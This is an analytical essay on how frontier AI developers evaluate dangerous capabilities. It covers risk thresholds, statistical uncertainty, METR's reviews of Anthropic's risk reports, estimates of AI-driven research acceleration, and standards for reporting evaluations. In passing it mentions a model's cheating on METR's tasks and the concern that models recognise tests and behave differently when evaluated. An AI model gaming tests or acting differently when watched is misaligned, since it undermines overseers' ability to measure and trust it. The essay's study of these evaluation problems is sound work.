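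A more serious difficulty is that many small increases can add up. Suppose ten open models are released in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.002 over the best earlier model. With 100 attackers, each release adds only 0.2 expected successes, which a developer might consider negligible. After the tenth release, each attacker's chance of success has risen by 0.02 and the expected number of successes by 2, the same as with the single open-weight release in the first example. gpt-oss has likewise become part of the baseline for later models, including whatever small amount it added in biology.

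A developer may be right that its own decision makes little difference if the other nine models will appear anyway. Defenders may also cope better with ten small increases than with one large one, because they have time to adapt. But every developer can make the same argument, and the total increase still happens. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable basis for one developer's decision, but a government that sets rules for all developers also needs to know the total increase since some fixed date. Developers could report both figures by testing each new model against the best tools available now and against those from, say, two years earlier.

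The harm formula also leaves out the harm that defenders prevent with the model. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, most of whom never use the model, and each has a 5% chance of success per year. That makes 50 expected successes a year. If defenders use the model to fix flaws and this lowers the chance to 4.5%, they prevent five expected successes, more than the two that the open release added. These numbers are invented, and the real balance depends on whether defenders find the flaws first and whether people install the fixes.

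Defenders have already benefited from frontier models. Two British government pilots used them to help identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI found and fixed several real problems in a test copy of its own research platform during a two-week exercise. Safeguards can hinder such work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after running into the guardrails on American frontier models, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports.

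These benefits make a better case for wide access in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. A model that reveals how to make a virus more dangerous may also help researchers develop a vaccine, but testing, producing and distributing one takes much longer. The case for releasing a model's weights could therefore be much weaker for biology, even if the measured Δ were the same for a cyberattack and a biological attack.

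## How results are turned into thresholds and release decisions

Most of the terms in the harm formula are guesses, so developers rarely decide on a release by calculating expected harm. Instead, they set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a policy or law requires stronger measures. A developer that sets its thresholds early decides what it will do before a finished model and a launch date give it a reason to be lenient.

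### Levels and what follows from them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Testing this directly would require attacking such systems, so OpenAI has to infer this ability from simulations and selected targets.

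Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. Another threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy relies heavily on published reasoning. Anthropic expects to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, with a broader analysis than each new model's system card.

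An evaluator can reach three conclusions about any threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model doubles novices' chance of success at a laboratory task, and an uplift trial estimates the risk ratio.

| 95% interval for the risk ratio | Conclusion about a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 4.1 | The model has crossed it |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | The model has not crossed it |
| 0.74 to 2.62 | The trial does not settle the matter |

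The last interval is the one Hong and colleagues estimated in their laboratory trial, which neither proved nor ruled out a doubling.

A policy therefore needs a default for cases where the results don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that treats these cases as below the threshold benefits from weak tests, because a trial with fewer participants gives a wider confidence interval and is less likely to show a crossing. Treating them as above the threshold gives the developer a reason to pay for a better trial.

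OpenAI followed the cautious default with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, Reuters reported, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began the staged release.

OpenAI acted about three weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it still released the model. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the case for release depends on how well the safeguards work and who gets access. Astra's results on AISI's cyber range don't help settle either point, because they come from tests without the safeguards.

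Anthropic used the same default for known biological weapons in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. For novel weapons, it makes the stronger claim that its models have not crossed the threshold, CB-2. But it has also changed that threshold. According to The Next Web, CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

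Under the old wording, that finding would at least have made it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. There are reasons for the new wording, since a shortage of experts may be what prevents most groups from developing a novel weapon, and "significantly help" is vague. Mowshowitz thinks a model replacing an expert is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about other dangers too. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because nobody would adopt strict rules that could never be loosened. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

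A risk rating can also change without any change in the model's capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating accounts for safeguards, so discovering that one had been missing was enough to raise it.

### Why arguments from inability weaken

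The easiest way to show that a model is below a threshold is to show that it fails a task that is easier than causing the harm. For example, a model that can't fix a simple bug can't run a research laboratory. This argument from inability assumes that any model capable of the harm would pass the test, and that the evaluator brought out the model's full ability.

Once models pass the test, the developer can no longer use it as evidence that they are safe. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, though, because a model that fixes the bug may still be unable to run a laboratory.

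Suppose 80% of the models below a threshold in one generation fail a test, and only 5% of those above it do. A failure then divides the odds that a model is above the threshold by 16. A few generations later, 95% of models below the threshold pass, and so do 99% of those above it. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so the test has saturated and its results barely distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

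The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated AI research no longer detect gains in capability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company still rates this risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

A developer can replace saturated tests with harder ones, but different measures may then give conflicting results. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index underestimates a model built for internal research. Anthropic's conclusion about the research threshold could depend on which measure it gave more weight.

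### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can answer such a question without making a value judgement. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

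On this view, an evaluator who declares that a model "does not reach CB-2" has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong. Two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results simply because one worries more about a pandemic and the other about denying biologists a useful tool.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He also pointed out that a single hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so the scientist has no single measure of how bad an error would be. The claim that a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, matters to a bank, an insurer and a developer choosing a release date.

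Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. His answer is convincing for an ideal reasoner, but an actual evaluator has to stop investigating at some point and write down a number, and when to stop depends partly on what is at stake.

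Heather Douglas made a different objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which contained malignant tumours. Counting borderline cases as malignant risks overstating the danger of dioxin, and counting them as benign risks understating it. Pathologists make these choices before anyone calculates a probability, so leaving the final decision to someone else does not remove value judgements from the measurement.

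METR faced a similar choice when it decided how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It reported the time horizon under all three rules, so readers worried about different errors could see how much the choice of rule changed the result.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, even if nobody can achieve it fully. An evaluator who reports a probability or a range lets a government and a developer apply different standards to the same evidence. A rating of "low" makes this harder, because a reader can't tell whether it means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether the evaluator has already factored in the severity of the harm.

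### When a restriction is worthwhile

If someone does provide a probability, a simple rule connects it to a decision. Let p be the chance that an unrestricted release causes a particular loss L, and let C be the cost of a restriction that would prevent it. The restriction is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L shows that the restriction is worthwhile when p is above C/L. The table applies the rule to a probability of 1%.

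| Loss compared with the cost of restriction | Expected loss at 1% | Worth restricting at 1%? | Probability at which it becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.5 times the cost | No | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 10 times the cost | Yes | 0.1% |

Two people can therefore agree that the probability is 1% and still disagree about the restriction, without either misreading the evidence. For the same reason, it can be reasonable to act because a threshold crossing has not been ruled out. If the loss is 1,000 times as large as the burden of the restriction, an evaluator would have to show that the probability is below 0.1% to justify doing nothing, and few of the tests described so far could show that.

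The p in the rule is the probability of the loss, not of crossing a threshold. If there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a 5% chance of the loss if it has and nobody restricts it, then p is 1%. A developer might overreact to the 20%, or might see that a crossing is "unlikely" and never calculate p.

The rule also assumes that the restriction works completely. If it prevents only a share e of the expected loss, the condition becomes p × e × L > C. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost and has a probability of 1%, a restriction that prevents 5% of it is no longer worthwhile, because the expected benefit is only half the cost. The share could be that low if attackers can switch to a similar open-weight model.

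The threshold also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay through lost sales, while most of the loss from a pandemic would fall on other people. If that loss would be 1,000 times the cost of a restriction and the developer counts only a tenth of it, the developer breaks even at a probability of 1%, where the expected benefit to the public is ten times the cost. A developer can therefore be honest about the probability and still restrict too little, which is one argument for outside review.

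### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and, in an assessment published in May, agreed with the conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

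Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in general because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version of the assessment, shows that the survey could establish little.

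The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had believed the chance was 30%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But a 30% chance is far from very low. Even if a model that met the threshold led to the loss in only one case in ten, p would be 3%, which is enough to justify a restriction when the loss is 50 times the cost.

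Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic originally counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

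The survey's wording could also have affected the answers. Its title referred to the safety level at issue, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could accurately judge how AI affects their work, based on its own trials, including an earlier one in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Such overestimates would make the model look more capable, while the wording would make it look less capable, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

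Anthropic considered the risk low because its model, Opus 4.6, could not fully automate research. METR agreed that the model could not do this but was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low. It argued that progress might accelerate dramatically without full automation if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction.

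METR accepted the final conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. It had relied on similar evidence in March, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment, but several weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident.

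Experience after release is good evidence of whether a model was safe to release, but developers have to decide before they have it. They can use an older model's record to argue for releasing a similar new one, though the argument is weaker if the new model is much more capable. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so public use will not provide this evidence for it.

Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It didn't veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR was able to publish an unfavourable judgement of the evidence, which is some reassurance that it was free to disagree.

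### What "twice as fast" means

By August, Anthropic's threshold depended less on whether AI could fully automate research than on how much faster the research was going. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a forum post about the August Risk Report, quotes Anthropic's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic judged that it had not reached this level. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) words the judgement slightly differently, saying that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

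These descriptions use different baselines. Let G be the current rate of progress, G₀ the rate before AI assistance, and G* the rate Anthropic would achieve today, with its present staff and computers, if nobody used AI. Then:

G / G₀ = (G / G*) × (G* / G₀)

The left side is the total acceleration. The first factor on the right is the acceleration due to AI, and the second is due to everything else, such as a larger staff. If, without AI, Anthropic would now be 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that speed by 1.6, the total is 2.08. Anthropic's progress would then be more than twice as fast as before, but the acceleration due to AI would still be less than a doubling.

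Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, but does not specify whether this was the total speedup or only AI's part. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR published a measured acceleration of 1.9 and a broader judgement of about 2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's measured figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

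Other figures from the same year sound comparable but measure something else.

| Estimate | What increased | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| August Risk Report: below 2 | Pace of Anthropic's AI research | Progress before AI assistance or, in Benzinga's description, the same work without AI |
| Opus 5.5 system card: at least 1.5 | Described only as a speedup | Not specified in Mowshowitz's account |
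| METR, measured: 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | Growth in the same index before then |
| METR, overall judgement: about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Kwa: above 2 | A researcher's total output, thanks to coding agents | The same researcher's output without them |
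| Employees' own estimates: about 12 | Their own productivity | Their productivity without AI |

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated research uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because coding is only part of the job. For example, if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, it would double. Kwa tried several economic models, and all of them gave an uplift above 2, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

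Doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the pace of progress, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish or compete for the same computers. The twelvefold figure is therefore less dramatic than it sounds. It comes from informal polls and interviews in which employees reported twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, 2026). METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence.

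The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose almost twice as fast per year as before, but this means that Anthropic's progress was almost twice as fast only if a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The interpretation of METR's time horizons similarly depends on the curve that METR fits. Anthropic's index also favours tasks that a program can check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

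METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. One way to interpret it is as a share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the rise, the pace would have been 1.2 without the additional AI. AI then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which is less than a doubling.

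But Anthropic's staff already used coding assistants during METR's baseline period, in 2024 and 2025. If those assistants had already made the company 20% faster, the full effect of AI today would be 1.67 × 1.2, or almost exactly 2. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move Anthropic across its threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the investigation and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's central estimate supports her if total acceleration is what counts, but its range of 1.3 to 3 leaves open whether Anthropic has crossed. If Anthropic applied the default it used for Claude Opus 4, it would act as if it had. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic said that less confidence in its models' inability would require more comprehensive Risk Reports, so the immediate consequence would be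 a fuller argument rather than a pause.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), a German translation of the opening of METR's report, includes reasons to doubt the estimate in both directions. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had at times understated models' effects in the real world. METR's team still disagreed about the evidence after examining it. Most of them had settled on a pace of about twice the earlier one.

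Outsiders can't do much to resolve the disagreement. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also reviewed public and private versions of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration at the time.

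Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold the methods behind the speedup, but a weaker one for leaving it unclear where the company stands relative to its own threshold, since Anthropic could disclose that without revealing the methods.

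McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stands in relation to its policy. Anthropic does not appear to have published it yet.

### Do companies explain why their results imply safety?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that their evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. His main complaint was that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe, or which scores would have changed their minds.

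OpenAI judged that its o3 model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that level. In three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or substantially outperformed the human experts. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was still below that level. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the key steps towards a weapon. The results it published came from six multiple-choice tests and included no comparison with human performance.

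Stein-Perlman also thought that companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, although METR had obtained 0.51 from an earlier version of Sonnet. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On another AI research test, Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15, which rose to about 0.72 when the model was allowed several attempts.

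Some readers defended the companies' demanding standards for calling a model dangerous. One argued that the tests left out long-term memory and continuous learning, so a model could do well on them and still be of little use in practice. In that case, high thresholds would be reasonable and poor elicitation would matter less, but the reader still agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Another asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. If Rudner is right, that question has no purely technical answer, but a developer can still state the standard it used.

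The reply about memory supports high thresholds only if the harm requires the missing abilities. An attacker who needs a model to find one software flaw may not need it to remember last month's work. Developers would also still have to show that a high score does not translate into practical help.

The 2026 reports address some of the criticism. Anthropic identified the survey as the main basis for its February conclusion, and METR had no remaining complaints about how clearly the revised version would present the evidence. METR could find the weak steps because Anthropic had written them down. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits the August Risk Report with disclosing much alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal.

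Like Stein-Perlman, METR's May review nevertheless found that the reported survey could not support a rating of very low risk. *wunan's Shortform* reproduces a critic's similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic system card, that all the company's AI research tests were close to saturation and that it provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. The card also gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 among heavy users, which the critic suspected was inflated. It therefore did not give readers good grounds for either accepting or dismissing the danger.

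For novel weapons, Anthropic now has to explain how it distinguishes a model that gives an expert team significant help from one that replaces a missing expert. A virology score does not show which of these a model can do. One possible test would compare teams that have the model but lack a particular specialist with teams that have the specialist but no model. If the teams with the model did clearly worse at the specialist's usual work, Anthropic would have direct evidence that the model was not a substitute, even if it saved those teams a great deal of time.

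## What an evaluation report has to state

For outsiders to be able to check a developer's conclusion, the evaluation report has to state the result and its uncertainty, the conditions needed to reproduce it, and the argument that connects the result to a claim about a particular deployment setting.

For the invented refusal test, the result is zero harmful replies out of 520, with an upper bound of about 0.57% on the failure rate. The conditions include the model version, the prompts, the number of tries per prompt and how the grader marked the replies. The argument might be that a homework app can use the model because pupils' requests resemble the test prompts and the app allows only short conversations.

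A report can cover one of these thoroughly and still leave out useful information about another. If it describes the conditions in full but gives no argument, a reader could rerun the test, get zero again, and still not know why the developer considers the app safe. A reader given the argument without the conditions can't find out whether the grader missed half of the harmful replies.

### Standards for reporting

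System cards descend from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document about a machine-learning model that describes its intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and its performance for different groups of people. Model cards worked well for models with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, because the developer could name the setting and test the model for it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a list of intended uses is much less helpful for judging which settings a score applies to.

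*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more detailed standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. Some cover how the judgement was made, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed.

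In one of the standard's example answers, a fictional developer states in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, because the multiple-choice test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. Readers can then tell what the developer should conclude from a score of 55% or 75%.

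STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as it disclosed enough for readers to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing broader guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a first public draft, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers, urges NIST to include reliability as well, because accuracy alone does not show whether a model behaves consistently. A companion document, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how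 statistical models can often estimate a score's uncertainty more precisely than current methods. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a kind of evaluation that STREAM does not yet cover.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also focuses on running automated tests well. It explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish a score that readers don't know how to use.

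The European Union's Code of Practice calls for a more detailed safety argument. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm to the public. Providers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, justifying why the remaining risk is acceptable and describing foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signing is voluntary, but providers must comply with the underlying law either way. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show by other means that they do.

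California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it covers how developers interpret a result as well as the result itself.

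In its 13 November 2026 post advising other developers, which Ryan quotes, Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Readers can judge such a comparison only if they know which evaluations the company used and whether it ran them the same way on both models.

| Standard | Result | Conditions | Argument | Status |
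|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | Performance, including by group | Test data and measures | Intended and unsuitable uses | Voluntary |
| STREAM (2025) | Typical or best score, uncertainty, number of runs | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, grading, human comparison | Scores that would rule a capability in or out, evidence that would overturn the conclusion | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (2026 draft) | Analysis of the scores | How the evaluator ran the benchmark | Objectives, and benchmarks that fit them | Voluntary |
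| EU Safety and Security chapter (2025) | Evaluation results | Methods and sample outputs | Why the risk is acceptable, and when it would stop being so | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's law (2025) | Summary of results | Role of outside evaluators | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Binding on the largest developers |
| Anthropic's advice (2026) | Statistical uncertainty | Test configuration, checks of AI graders against human experts | Measures that fit the behaviour at issue | Voluntary |

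### What published reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available. Usually, two researchers scored each evaluation separately, all three researchers then settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

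Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. No single evaluation came close to that combined total. The best-reported evaluation of Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. For o3, one evaluation met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot just by copying one another's reporting practices.

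None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or stated what concrete findings would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most for the argument, because a reader can't tell whether any score would have counted as dangerous.

A report that leaves out human scores can mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison is rough, but it still gives a very different impression from a chart that shows only Gemini models.

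On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored the older o1 in only one of two question formats. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that both models scored 59%, which may be the highest score that this format could usefully measure. When SecureBio later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so few readers could have known how much the choice of format mattered.

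For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports appeared before the standard did, so low scores don't show that the companies ignored it. STREAM counts only what a single document contains, which could lower the score of a developer that puts its argument elsewhere, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Their contents list for novel weapons covers the threat, the models' use and capabilities, the safeguards and an overall assessment of risk.

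Broader surveys have found mixed results. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models and gave safety evaluation a quarter of the weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucinations and child safety. Anthropic's 80% is much higher than 11 criteria out of 23, but the two studies covered different models, and STREAM requires far more detail about each test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. It covers much more than evaluations, so a low score may have little to do with safety testing.

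Nobody appears to have published a comparable STREAM assessment of 2026 system cards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) tried to use public evidence to compare ten models on seven indicators, including capability, robustness to attack and privacy. It had to estimate 13 of the 70 values, and the rest came from tests that developers and researchers had run in different ways, so its table is more useful for showing which evidence is missing than for ranking the models.

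The EvalEval Coalition, which had collected about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models by June 2026, treats each undisclosed detail as a claim that the evaluator chose not to make. This is fair when a report only gives a score, but too generous when a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That conclusion implies that the elicitation was good enough to reveal the ability if the model had it, so a developer who doesn't describe the elicitation has made a claim without giving the evidence for it.

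### One claim rewritten

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR criticised this survey in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The details METR made public allow a fuller version of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Fuller version |
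|---|---|
| Result | At first, 11 of 16 employees gave the lowest answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and then counted all 16 as a no, although one had not directly answered again. |
| Conditions | The question allowed for modest improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic followed up only the answers that suggested danger. |
| Setting | Research inside Anthropic, with its own staff and tools, over the next three months. |
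| Assumptions | Employees can judge what the model could do. Those who answered "unlikely" meant a chance well below 50%. The follow-up did not push anyone towards a no. |
| Finding that would overturn it | For example, two or more employees put the chance at 10% or higher, or the model completes half of a recent hire's projects without help. |

The last row is invented because Anthropic would have to choose its own conditions, preferably before the survey. The survey's lowest answer option covered too wide a range to produce the first of these findings, but asking each employee for a percentage would have fixed this with almost no extra effort.

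The fuller version is weaker than the original because it describes only what a small sample of 16 employees thought. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had immediately answered "unlikely", up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed. But readers can now see where to object. They might accept the claim if they trust the employees' judgement, or ask for the test with a recent hire's projects if they don't.

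The setting also limits the conclusions an evaluation supports. To conclude from this survey that the risk of catastrophe was very low, Anthropic also had to assume that only a model able to replace its researchers would be dangerous. METR questioned that assumption.

A claim based on the model's behaviour in tests would also have to assume that evaluation awareness did not change that behaviour. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Stating the assumption next to each result it affects would help readers more than a general warning elsewhere, because low capability scores depend on it much more than high ones.

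### What developers can reasonably withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. For example, a test question about modifying a virus could help an attacker if it appeared with its correct answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest removing the pathogen's name and the technical steps but keeping the rest of the question, so readers can still see that it required a detailed laboratory protocol rather than a textbook fact.

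Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. This is a good reason to keep most of a test set private, but not all of it. Reed and colleagues point out that a single example carries much less risk than the whole set and still shows readers what kind of task the model faced.

Commercial secrets are harder to assess from outside. A developer's elicitation methods may be valuable to competitors and may also help attackers get more out of a model. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, Anthropic says it removed passages to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. That gives many people a chance to notice a problem, but they all work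 for the company or help govern it.

These reasons for withholding information apply mostly to the conditions of a test. A developer can usually publish the score, its uncertainty and the finding that would have changed its conclusion without revealing how to make a weapon or train a model. But an argument that a model can't help with a novel weapon may depend on which step is hardest, and naming that step could guide an attacker. Even so, sensitive details rarely justify withholding the whole argument.

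Bowen and colleagues, who argued for reporting results with and without safeguards, also proposed that developers who won't publish more should at least disclose whether a model exceeded thresholds they had specified in advance. This is useful because it tells the public how the developer classified the model, but it doesn't let anyone check the classification.

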